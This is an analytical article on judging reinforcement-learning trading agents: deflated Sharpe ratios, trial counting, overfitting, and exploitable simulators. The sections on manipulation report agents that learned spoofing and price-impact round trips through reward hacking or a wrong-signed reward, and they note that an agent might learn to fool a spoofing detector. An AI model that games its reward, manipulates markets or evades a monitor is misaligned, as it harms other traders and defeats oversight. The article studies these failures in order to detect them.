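DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) SR²) ]

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

Here SR is the winning backtest's Sharpe ratio per period (for example, daily rather than annualized), T is the number of periods, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone. The skewness g₃ is negative when big losses are more common than big gains, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how common extreme returns are (3 for a normal distribution).

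*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, gives the example of a strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The strategy was the best of 100 trials, whose annualized Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. Its returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

- The daily ratio is 2.5/√252 = 0.157.
- The luck threshold is √(0.5/252) × 2.53 = 0.113, or 1.79 a year.
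- The top of the fraction is (0.1575 − 0.1127) × √1249 = 1.58.
- The bottom is √(1 + 0.472 + 0.056) = 1.24.
- The DSR is Z(1.58/1.24) = Z(1.28) = 0.90.

This is below the usual standard of 0.95. If the strategy had been the only one tried, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be above 0.9999. With 45 trials and the same variance, the result would be 0.951, just enough to pass.

A DSR of 0.90 means that a worthless winner would do this well about 10% of the time. The probability that the winner is "totally spurious", which is the tutorial's question, need not be 10%, because it also depends on how common good strategies are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strategies are good, and a test passes half of those and 5% of the other 900. Then 50 good strategies and 45 worthless ones pass, so nearly half of the strategies that pass are worthless.

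This confusion is one of five common errors listed in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a working paper by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, which also gives methods for estimating the share of passes that are false. The published version, *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), proposes these corrections as a new standard for reporting. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, by López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), derives a standard error for the Sharpe ratio that also accounts for the fact that turbulent days tend to come in runs. Neither refinement removes the need to know how many strategies were tried.

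### Counting the trials of a learning agent

Counting the versions tried is much harder with reinforcement learning than with trading rules designed by hand, where the researcher can at least write down each one. Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how far each update changes the agent, and on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The researcher may also try several versions of the reward and save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during training.

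Ten hyperparameter settings, five seeds, three reward functions and twenty checkpoints make 3,000 agents. If the researcher compared all of them on one year of validation data and their results were independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio from luck alone would be 3.56. If the paper reports only "ten hyperparameter settings", a reader would calculate 1.57 instead.

Gort and colleagues estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) for trained agents. They train and validate each set of hyperparameters on every split of the data, average the results, and count the set as one trial. A new seed or reward counts as another trial only if the researcher enters it as a separate setting. They also describe FinRL-Podracer, a cloud system that ranks agents with different hyperparameters and keeps the one with the highest return. They regard this as hyperparameter tuning, so each agent in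 the ranking should count as a trial.

Training is itself a search, and a single run passes through a huge number of policies. Bailey and colleagues show that even a simple trading rule with seven on-off switches has 128 versions, and the expected best Sharpe ratio among them is above 2.6 on one year of data. Twenty switches would give about a million versions and a ratio of 4.9. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers, so there is no sensible value of N, the number of strategies tried, for judging its score on its training data.

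In practice, a researcher can count a whole training run as one trial by measuring the agent on data the training algorithm never used. The PBO paper has a similar rule for guided searches, where only the final outcome of each search is entered in the table. Counting a run as one trial works if the researcher always keeps the final agent, but if they pick the checkpoint with the best validation result, every checkpoint counts as a trial.

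The results of 3,000 agents are correlated, so they count as fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Two checkpoints from the same run may make nearly the same trades, and agents with different seeds may all hold the same rising shares. Suppose 100 trials have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Each result then combines luck shared by all the trials with luck of its own, and only the second kind helps one trial beat the rest. The expected best ratio is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it from 2.53 to 0.80, less than the expected best of three independent trials. The shared luck can still raise all 100 results at once.

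Researchers therefore try to estimate an effective number of independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds the underlying patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of returns. The estimate can depend heavily on how much of the variation the patterns are required to explain. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, one pattern explains 90% of the variation, but it takes 50 to explain 95%.

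A later approach, which López de Prado proposed in 2018, is to group trials with similar returns into clusters and use the number of clusters as N. The researcher combines the returns in each cluster into one series, usually giving steadier strategies more weight, and computes V from the Sharpe ratios of these series. This is easier to interpret than counting patterns, since a cluster might consist of all the seeds of one design. The researcher still has to decide how similar two agents must be to count as one.

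If the 8,800 monthly trading rules had been independent, the expected best ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is roughly what 100 independent trials would produce on average, although a single experiment gives only a rough indication of the effective number of trials.

### Lost discoveries and hidden trials

A correction strict enough to reject lucky strategies will also reject many good ones. A good strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 72% chance of passing the deflated Sharpe ratio test at 0.95, given five years of normally distributed returns and no other trials. If it is one of 100 independent trials whose ratios vary only by luck, it needs a measured ratio of about 1.87 to pass, and its chance drops to about 3%. It would then need more than 17 years of data for a 50% chance of passing.

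Simpler corrections can be even harsher. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* converts an annualized Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of years, and raises the required t-ratio as the number of tests grows. A single test with a t-ratio of 3.0 has a p-value of about 0.0027. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of tests, so after 100 tests it becomes 0.27. This correction is far too severe if the 100 tests are nearly identical.

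A related weakness of the deflated ratio is that it counts all the variance across trials as luck. In the tutorial's example that variance was 0.5, but luck alone would produce only about 0.2 over five years, and the rest may come from real differences in skill. With a variance of 0.2, the same strategy would score 0.993 and pass easily.

One way to limit the loss of power is to run fewer trials. LeCompte's *Sharper Sharpe Ratio?* describes a stopping rule from the original deflated Sharpe paper. The researcher lists the configurations that make sense in theory, tests a random 37% of them, and then tests the rest one at a time until one beats all the earlier ones. This reduces the number of trials, but the ones already run still count.

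Unreported trials are harder to deal with. Bailey and colleagues compare them to an old fraud in which a manager emails a stock market forecast to thousands of people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast. Of 102,400 initial recipients, 100 will receive ten correct forecasts in a row, unaware of the other 102,300. Unreported backtests can mislead in the same way without anyone intending fraud. Researchers also build on published strategies that survived somebody else's search, and as CXO Advisory's *True vs. Snooped Sharpe Ratios* notes, those inherited trials are hard to count.

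Bailey and colleagues want researchers to disclose every trial. If a researcher doesn't, a reader can still calculate the largest number of independent trials at which the strategy would pass, and judge whether the researcher plausibly ran so few. For the tutorial's strategy, that number is about 45. For large searches, a rough guess at the number of trials is often good enough, because going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises the luck threshold by less than a fifth.

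Disclosure can also mislead. Adding hopeless strategies to the table raises the favourite's rank and so lowers the PBO. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the PBO to guide the search for a strategy, because the search would then overfit to the PBO.

"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" adds that PBO does not check whether the backtest itself is correct, for example whether it charges the right trading costs. Neither does the deflated Sharpe ratio. The agent that traded on bid-ask bounce would have a daily Sharpe ratio of about 20, or more than 300 annualized. No correction for luck would reject this result, however many trials the researcher declared, because almost none of the agent's profit came from luck.

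## Experiments that change trading costs and price impact

A researcher can measure how much of an agent's profit depends on a missing cost by training the agent without that cost, stopping its learning, and then running it in a simulator that charges the cost. If nothing else changes, any drop in profit is due to the missing cost. Training a new agent under the cost does not isolate this effect, because the new agent will also make different trades.

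### A flat fee against an impact model

Abbade and Costa trained a new agent for each cost model. They used five standard reinforcement learning algorithms to trade the shares of the Nasdaq 100 index, with daily data from January 2010 to January 2026. Some agents paid a flat fee of 10 basis points on every trade. The others paid costs from the Almgren-Chriss model, a standard description of what large orders cost. For an order of x shares at price P, with daily volatility σ and average daily volume V, the model has three terms:

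- spread: ε|x|P, where ε is half the spread, set to 5 basis points
- temporary impact: βσ(x/V)|x|P, the cost of using up the shares on offer
- permanent impact: ½ασ(x/V)|x|P

The last term includes a factor of ½ because the order moves the price by ασ(x/V)P in total, and the trader pays half of that move on the average share. The move also affects the agent's later trades and shrinks by half every five days.

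Per dollar traded, the cost is ε + (β + α/2)σ|x|/V. Suppose α and β are both 1 and the daily volatility is 2%. An order for 0.2% of daily volume then costs 5.6 basis points, and an order for 1% costs 8. Orders below 1.67% of daily volume cost less under this more realistic model than under the flat fee of 10 basis points.

These are the main results for the share-trading task. PPO and TD3 are two of the five algorithms, and "tuned" means a search program chose the settings.

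| Agent | Measure | Flat fee | Impact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned TD3 | Daily turnover | 19% | 1% |
| Untuned TD3 | Daily trading cost | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Untuned TD3 | Total return | 22% | 18% |
| Tuned PPO | Total return | 34% | 25% |
| Tuned PPO | Sharpe ratio | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Tuned TD3 | Total return | 24% | 30% |
| Tuned TD3 | Sharpe ratio | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Abbade and Costa tested every agent under the cost model it had trained on. They did not re-score any flat-fee agent under the impact model, so PPO's drop from 34% to 25% does not measure how much of its flat-fee profit was false.

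PPO's trading costs are also far too small to explain the gap. With the flat fee, it traded 1.3% of its portfolio a day, which costs about a third of a percentage point a year. With the impact model, it traded 1.1% a day and its trading costs fell by 55%, which works out to roughly 5.3 basis points per dollar traded, about half the flat fee. It still earned less, so the gap must come from which shares the two agents held and when. Re-scoring the flat-fee agent under the impact model would probably have raised its return slightly.

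Costs matter much more for untuned TD3. A cost of $200,000 a day at 19% turnover implies a portfolio of about $1 billion and annual fees of nearly 5% of its value. The fall in turnover to 1% is the best evidence in the study that the cost model changes what an agent learns. But the study has only one backtest for each combination of algorithm, cost model and tuning, and a second pair of runs with different random seeds might show a much smaller difference.

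Abbade and Costa reserved 2025 for the final test. One of their agents has a total return of 32% and an annualized return of 19.35%, which fits a period of about 19 months, so the reported totals probably include part of 2024 that was also covered by the tuning data. Over 19 months, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.8, while the Sharpe differences in the table are 0.03 and 0.2. The returns are hardly more informative. The two PPO portfolios had volatilities of 19% and 15%, and if their returns had a correlation of 0.9, a gap of about 11 points in either direction would be ordinary over that period.

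The study also includes a task with borrowed money and short selling, and one in which the agent divides a portfolio among the shares. In the fourteen main comparisons across all three tasks, the impact model raised the return in six and lowered it in eight. One test period is enough to show that agents trade differently under different costs, but not to show which cost model produces better traders.

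The training records are more worrying because they show the PPO agent trading more and more on data it had already seen, even though the impact model charged it for price impact. Without tuning, its average order grew from 1% to 2.4% of daily volume over the course of training, and its daily turnover grew from 2.2% to 7.9%. Tuning kept both numbers much lower, but they still rose.

### Round trips that profit from their own impact

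Some impact formulas permit dynamic arbitrage, in which a trader profits from their own price impact. Suppose a trader buys four shares, one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by one cent, so the price goes from 100.00 to 100.04. Each order trades halfway between the prices before and after it, so the four shares cost 100.02 on average. If impact is proportional to order size, selling all four at once pushes the price back to 100.00. The sale also averages 100.02 per share, so the trader breaks even.

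If impact instead grows with the square root of order size, the purchases cost the same, but selling four shares at once pushes the price down by only two cents. The shares sell for an average of 100.03, and the trader gains a cent per share without knowing anything about the company or the market.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent can find such a round trip by trial and error. In their simulated market the agent trades vₜ shares at step t, with a minus sign for sales:

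- price after the trade: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + noise
- price the agent pays or receives: Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ
- permanent impact: f(v) = θ|v|^δ, with the same sign as v

The agent's final cash is −Σ vₜ(Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ). The starting price drops out because the purchases and sales cancel, and the noise averages zero. This leaves an expected profit of

E = −Σₜ vₜ Σ_{j<t} f(vⱼ) − κ Σₜ vₜ²

If δ is 1, permanent impact is linear and the formula simplifies to (θ/2 − κ) Σvₜ². Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003, so every round trip would lose money if impact were linear. But they set δ to 0.1, which makes impact so concave that an order twenty times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far.

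Suppose the agent buys a shares at each of the first 20 of the market's 21 steps and sells them all at the last. Each purchase raises the price by θa^0.1 per share, so the purchases cost (0 + 1 + … + 19)θa^1.1 = 190θa^1.1 more than they would at the starting price. The sale of 20a shares, at 20θa^0.1 above the starting price, brings in an extra 400θa^1.1. The gain from permanent impact is therefore 210θa^1.1, or 0.021a^1.1. Temporary impact costs κ(20a² + 400a²), or 0.126a². The expected profit is the gain minus this cost, and it is largest when a is 0.070, at 5.1 × 10⁻⁴.

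Almost all of the temporary cost comes from the single large sale, so it pays to spread the selling over a few steps:

| Steps spent selling | Best purchase per step | Expected profit (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 0.218 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 9.2 |

These profits depend heavily on the exponent δ. With δ = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the best plan of this type would earn about 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a twentieth as much.

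### What the manipulating agent learned

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent for 500 episodes of 21 steps each. It saw only the time, its holdings and the price. For comparison they gave a second method the correct impact formula, but made it estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders before calculating the best plan. They also tested two plans that used the true parameters. Here is the average profit over 1,000 test runs, in units of 10⁻⁴:

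| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with one buying rate and one selling rate | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Best plan from a numerical search | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The learning agent's profit was statistically significant at the two lower volatilities but not at the highest. Volatility doesn't change a fixed plan's expected profit, but it makes the profit harder to detect. At the highest volatility, the standard deviation of the agent's result across runs was 0.0434, nearly 90 times a profit of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Telling such a profit from zero would take about 30,000 test runs. The highest volatility is also the realistic one, since Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft shares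 in 2018.

The huge losses in the third row show how optimization can exploit estimation errors. At the highest volatility, the estimate of κ from 500 orders had a standard error more than five times the true value. When the estimate is far too low, enormous trades look profitable, so the optimization selects them.

In training, the learning agent settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything on the 21st, when the rules forced it to close its position. This is the least profitable plan in the earlier table. The spread of its test results suggests that it bought about 0.048 shares per step. That would earn 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ on average, close to the reported 5 × 10⁻⁴.

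But it is doubtful that the agent learned this because manipulation paid. Its reward at each step was

rₜ = Sₜvₜ − κvₜ²

An agent that buys vₜ shares pays for them, so the first term should have a minus sign. As written, the term gives the agent a bonus equal to the full price of every share it buys. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the single-step reward is highest at vₜ = Sₜ/2κ, which is always a purchase, and that this is consistent with the agent's preference for buying. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the agent learned to sell first.

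Without discounting, the forced sale at the end should cancel the bonus. The rewards over a whole round trip would then add up to minus the gain from permanent impact, minus the temporary cost, so an agent that manipulated the price successfully would score worse. But the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step. For a share priced at 1, it gains 1 by buying at the first step and loses only 0.82 by selling at the last. The difference of 0.18 is hundreds of times larger than any profit from manipulation. With the corrected sign, discounting favours selling first in the same way.

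In this market, buying up to about 0.137 shares per step and then selling them all at once has a positive expected profit, and so does selling up to that many per step and then buying them all back at once. The agent's reward explains which direction it chose, but not why its trades were small, because a discounted bonus of 0.18 per share would justify trades large enough to lose money.

The experiment shows that an agent can end up with a manipulative strategy in a market that permits one, which may be what matters most to a regulator. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the agent discovered the opportunity. A control run with linear impact would help test that claim, because the agent's trades would then lose about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per round trip. If the agent still learned to buy for 20 steps, its behaviour would have nothing to do with manipulation.

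### Agents that learn to spoof

A trader can also profit by misleading other traders. Suppose an agent wants to sell 100 shares at 200.05, and nobody is buying. It places a large order to buy at 199.95, which makes demand look strong. Other traders expect the price to rise and buy the agent's shares at 200.05. The agent then cancels the large order. This is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

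An agent can learn to spoof only in an interactive simulator, where other traders react to its orders.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, filled a simulated exchange with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 traded whenever the price differed from their estimate. The remaining ten predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. Byrd first added a spoofer with hand-written rules and simulated 1,160 trading days. The spoofer made money, mainly at the expense of those ten traders. The other 1,000 did slightly better than before, presumably because the ten could no longer exploit them.

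Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a simple learning agent. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, cancel or refresh its orders, sell its holdings, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The reward had no term for spoofing, but the agent found that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

To discourage it, Byrd trained a neural network to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 actions. There were about 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2% came from the hand-written spoofer. The network gives each sequence a score D between 0 and 1, and Byrd used the score in two ways:

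- Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a successful trade by 1 − D.
- Action reranking multiplies the estimated value of each possible action by 1 − D before the agent chooses.

The agent stayed profitable and avoided spoofing, although spoofing would have earned it more. Action reranking can favor spoofing when the estimated values are negative. If a spoofing action has a value of −2 and a score of 0.9, its adjusted value is −0.2, which is higher than an honest action's value of −1. An agent might also learn to fool the detector. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making.

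The traders in this market follow fixed rules, so one could object that the ten victims were designed to be fooled. García Arenas (2025) answers part of this objection with real data in his Oxford thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, which includes a model of spoofing he developed with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang. The market maker in the model dislikes holding a large inventory, and the order book can be buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Nasdaq records show that a limit order to sell is most likely to fill when the book is buy-heavy, and a limit order to buy when it is sell-heavy. A market maker that wants to sell can therefore gain by placing a large buy order to make the book buy-heavy.

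The thesis derives conditions on these probabilities under which the best strategy includes manipulation, and finds that Nasdaq data meet them. It predicts that market makers who tolerate more inventory risk will manipulate more often. In an extension with two learning market makers, the algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

García Arenas concludes that algorithms will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's order book. This applies to an algorithm that finds the best strategy, which a real one may not do. The fill probabilities may also change once an agent acts on them, because they reflect how traders responded to past imbalances in the book. If a large share of those imbalances were fake, traders would have good reason to stop responding.

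### False profits and illegal ones

Spoofing can be profitable in real markets too, so profiting from it in a simulator is often not simulator exploitation. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange, and reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one with a record settlement of $920 million. An agent that spoofs when its designer did not intend it to is still reward hacking, even if the simulator models other traders perfectly.

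The size of the simulated profit can still be wrong. Suppose a spoof earns $100 and carries a one in a thousand chance of a $1 million fine. Its expected value is −$900, but a simulator without a regulator reports +$100. Leaving out the fine is a simulator error, just like leaving out the spread. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who wants to sell and can be fined for spoofing, and finds that the investor spoofs less as the fine increases.

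The US definition of spoofing refers to intent, and the Commission's guidance excludes reckless trading. Byrd therefore suggests that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. It still harms other traders as much as deliberate spoofing does.

The profits from round trips in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market are more likely to be false. Their impact formula assumes both that a large order moves the price less than proportionally to its size and that the whole move is permanent. The first assumption has plenty of empirical support, but the second is much less secure because real prices partly recover after a large order. Abbade and Costa cite theoretical models in which about two-thirds of the peak impact remains, and say that empirical estimates vary. The square-root law describes the price at the end of an order, so it doesn't establish whether the lasting part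 of the impact also grows less than proportionally with order size.

A similar trade could work in a real market if other traders chased the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a study by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump, driving the price up and then selling to the trend followers in an artificial market. Real markets also have trend followers, although they may be fewer or harder to fool.

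One way to separate these cases is to stop the other simulated traders from reacting to the agent. If the profit disappears, it came from their reactions, and the question becomes whether real traders react the same way. If the profit remains, it probably comes from the impact formula or the way the simulator fills orders.

### Measured gains from interactive simulators

In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, Zhang and Yu compared an agent trained in a responsive market with one trained on recorded prices. They divided the history of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 into stretches such as rising and falling markets. For each of ten stretches, they trained a program to imitate a trader with perfect foresight. A separate neural network then learned to predict the next price change from the ten programs' proposed trades. The learning agent's orders are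 added to these trades, so they can affect the price.

They tested the finished agent on 12 periods it had not seen:

| Average result | Trained in the interactive market | Trained on recorded prices | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1.98% | 0.97% | 0.96% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% |
| Return in rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 18.64% |
| Return in falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −14.19% |
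| Return in sideways markets | 0.32% | −1.55% | −1.56% |

Training in the interactive market doubled the return and nearly halved the largest loss compared with training on recorded prices. But the agent trained on recorded prices had learned little more than to buy and hold, so it is a weak baseline. The agent trained in the interactive market did better mostly by holding less of the fund when prices fell, and it earned less than the other agent when they rose. The averages are consistent with four periods of each market type. If rising markets had made up more than about 42% of the periods, with the rest split evenly among the other types, the agent trained on recorded prices would have had the higher return.

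The comparison also doesn't show that market impact caused the improvement. The interactive market gave the agent new price paths to learn from, and these could have made it more cautious even if its own trades had no effect. Training another agent in the same market, with its orders removed from the price calculation, would separate the two explanations. The price network learned only from historical prices, which don't show what would have happened if one more trader had placed an order, so its response to the agent is largely extrapolation.

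Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, measure impact more carefully. They run each simulated day twice with the same random seed, once with the agent's orders and once without, and take the difference in price as the agent's impact. In a real market, nobody can observe the same day without the agent's orders. They work for Simudyne, which makes the simulator, and they calibrated it to two days of trading in Hang Seng index futures. Their agent learns when to execute a large order, and it did better than simple schedules such as spreading the order evenly over the day. They did not compare it with an agent trained on replayed data.

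In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, Hafsi and Vittori (2024) likewise found that their agent beat standard schedules. It had 30 minutes to complete a large purchase in ABIDES and could act every second. The market contained 1,000 traders who placed random orders, 102 who traded on an estimate of the share's value, 12 who followed trends, and a group of market makers. Hafsi and Vittori argue that impact in ABIDES is realistic because it arises from the interaction of these traders rather than a formula. But they trained and tested the agent in the same simulated market, so its advantage could come from good execution in general or from the habits of these particular traders.

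### Whether adding impact only adds a new error

Some evidence suggests that a strategy can profit from the way a simulator generates prices. Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, notes that ABIDES and similar simulators use random processes that drift back towards a long-run level. Trend-following, order-book and value strategies tend to do well in such markets. Byrd built a new simulator, minABIDES, that uses the complete record of real Nasdaq orders for a given day and lets simulated traders trade against them. The same kinds of strategies lost money on average in minABIDES.

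This design keeps much of the detail of real order flow and lets the agent's orders change the order book. But the recorded orders still arrive at their original times, even if the agent has moved the price so far that their senders would have acted differently. The agent can therefore learn that certain orders will arrive whatever it does.

In Byrd's minABIDES experiments, an agent trained for 3 September 2024 had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 7.22 on later data from the same day. Half of its results lay between a loss of $245 and a gain of $245, with a median gain of $217, so most runs seem to have bet heavily on one direction of the same price move. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the agent varies, but not how it would do on other days.

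An agent rewarded for the current value of its portfolio can also earn rewards by pushing up the price of shares it already holds. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares and buys 100 more, which pushes the price up by one cent. Its existing shares gain $100 on paper, while the price impact adds at most $1 to the cost of the purchase. Selling would shrink or erase the gain, but the agent receives the reward before then. Zhang and Yu reward their agent for the change in its portfolio value over 230 minutes, at prices that its own orders affect, so it could in principle earn rewards this way. There is no sign that it did. The agent became more cautious, and the final test used historical prices, which its trades could not push up.

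A well-chosen impact formula need not introduce such an opportunity. In Abbade and Costa's model, permanent impact is linear and fades at a steady rate. Let c be the price move per share traded and r the fraction of a move that survives each day. If c stays constant, the expected cost of impact for trades x₁, x₂ and so on is

½c Σₛ Σₜ r^|s−t| xₛxₜ

This sum is never negative, so no round trip can profit from its own impact. But in practice c changes with volatility and trading volume. With impact that halves every five days, 87% of a price move remains the next day, so an agent could gain by buying one day and selling the next if c fell by more than about 26% overnight. That gain would have to exceed the spread and the temporary cost. If α and β are equal, the temporary cost alone always exceeds the gain.

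The concave formula in Olby and colleagues' simulator is less safe in theory. They estimate that the price change over one second grows with the net order flow raised to the power of about 0.7. Buying one unit in each of four seconds would then push the price up by four steps, while selling four units in one second would push it down by only 2.6 steps. The reactions of other simulated traders might cancel the difference. Their agent can't exploit it anyway, because it only chooses when to execute an order in one direction and can't make a round trip. Letting the agent both buy and sell would require a new check of the simulator.

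Designers can run such a check before any training. Tsaknaki and colleagues used a numerical optimizer, started from 500 random trading plans, to find the most profitable round trip in their market. The same search in another simulator would reveal many opportunities that an agent might later find, although it can miss some. If prices come from interacting traders and there is no formula to optimize, the designer can simulate round trips of different sizes and speeds, using paired runs to remove most of the noise. If a plan that ignores all market information makes money on average, the designer has to fix the simulator or explain which real traders would lose that money.

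## Experiments on agents fitted to past prices

Even in a simulator without errors, an agent can earn a false profit by memorizing the prices it trained on. Zhang, Duan and colleagues showed this with artificial prices in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023). Each price series was a random walk with some trend and volatility. The agent saw the last 30 price changes and had to sell a holding for more than the average price over the period. The past changes could help only by revealing the trend and volatility, because the rest of the series was noise.

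| Price samples for training | Score in training | Score on new prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.03 | 1.41 |

Training on less data more than doubled the training score but lowered the score on new prices by almost a quarter. The agent trained on 1,000 samples had learned to sell nearly everything at the exact peak of a training series.

Running the simulator for longer doesn't reduce overfitting, because an agent that replays one year a million times with different trades still sees only that year's prices. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, the number of price samples an agent needs grows at least in proportion to the number of market situations it can tell apart. Ten indicators with three levels each make 59,049 situations, and twenty make about 3.5 billion, so adding indicators can easily make overfitting worse.

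Their remedy is to train part of the network to predict broad features of future prices, such as the trend, and to base the trades on those predictions. With 1,000 samples, this agent scored 2.16 in training and 1.96 on new prices. An agent that compressed the market data to two numbers, with no specified prediction target for them, scored about zero even with 100,000 samples.

Zhang and colleagues also compared twelve trained agents on the 100 most liquid Chinese shares. Each agent had 30 minutes to sell 0.5% of the previous day's volume. The agents trained on data from April to June 2022, and the final test used data from August. A method that Fang and colleagues published in 2021 ranked second in training, where it beat the average market price by 4.9 basis points. In the final test it ranked tenth and fell short of the average by 11.9 basis points. The method learns from a teacher that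 can see future prices, and much of what such a teacher does cannot be inferred from past prices.

The best new agent beat the average price by about 5 basis points in both periods, so it shows little sign of overfitting. But the simulator replays recorded order books, and if it fills limit orders too easily, the resulting profit would also look the same in both periods.

### Screening trained agents

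Gort and colleagues made an early attempt to screen out overfitted agents using the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). They took five-minute prices for ten cryptocurrencies from February to April 2022 and, for each agent, tried 50 of the 2,700 hyperparameter combinations. Fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one from the best 5%. They rejected any agent with a PBO of 10% or more, then tested all the agents, including the rejected ones, from 1 May to 27 June 2022, when the market crashed twice.

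PPO, TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Three of the agents used PPO and differed only in how Gort and colleagues validated the settings: on one later period (walk-forward), on each fifth of the data in turn (k-fold), or on every pair of fifths (combinatorial). They used the combinatorial method for the TD3 and SAC agents.

| Agent or benchmark | PBO | Screen | Return in the test | Volatility |
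|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, k-fold | 7.9% | Passed | −55.5% | 0.35% |
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | Passed | −35.0% | 0.20% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Passed | −59.1% | 0.35% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% | 0.28% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% | 0.38% |
| Equal amounts of all ten coins | – | – | −47.8% | 0.42% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | – | – | −50.8% | 5.81% |

(The index's volatility is probably a daily figure and the others are for five-minute steps, so they aren't comparable.)

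Apart from the combinatorial PPO agent, the results of Gort and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that less overfitted agents earn higher returns. TD3 passed the overfitting screen but lost as much as SAC, which failed it. The k-fold agent had the lowest probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) but lost six percentage points more than the rejected walk-forward agent. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between low PBO and high return is 0.5, and a random ordering of five agents would produce a correlation at least that high about 22% of the time.

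Using PBO this way is also a problem because PBO describes a selection procedure and gives little information about any single agent. A low PBO for TD3 only means that the chosen setting usually beats the median TD3 setting, which may also lose money. The screen never compares TD3 with PPO. After choosing the settings, Gort and colleagues retrained the agent on the whole training period, so the table they used to compute PBO doesn't include the agent they tested.

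*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) examines trading strategies that language models discover. It applies PBO to the whole search and enforces the rule that the table must include every strategy tried.

Some of the PBOs may also be low because the table includes settings that had little chance of working. The learning rates in the cryptocurrency study ranged from 0.000005 to 0.03, and an agent at the bottom of that range may barely learn. The combinatorial method also averages each setting's returns over ten validation sets, which reduces noise and tends to lower the PBO. The walk-forward agent had only one validation set, so its higher PBO may be partly due to a noisier measurement.

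The test covers 58 days of a falling market, in which an agent that held only cash would have ranked first. The combinatorial PPO agent had a bit less than half the volatility of the equal-weight portfolio, which suggests that it simply held less in coins and more in cash. Keeping 48% in that portfolio and 52% in cash would have given about the same volatility and a loss of roughly a quarter, before fees. The agent lost 35%, although some of the difference may be due to its 0.3% trading fee.

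*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports a similar result for Bitcoin. All four of its agents beat buying and holding in a test period when Bitcoin fell 34%. The agent with the best validation Sharpe ratio, 2.11 in a rising market, came third of the four in the test period, with a ratio of −0.55. When the market mostly moves one way, an agent's results depend mainly on how much it invests, so they are weak evidence of how well it times its trades.

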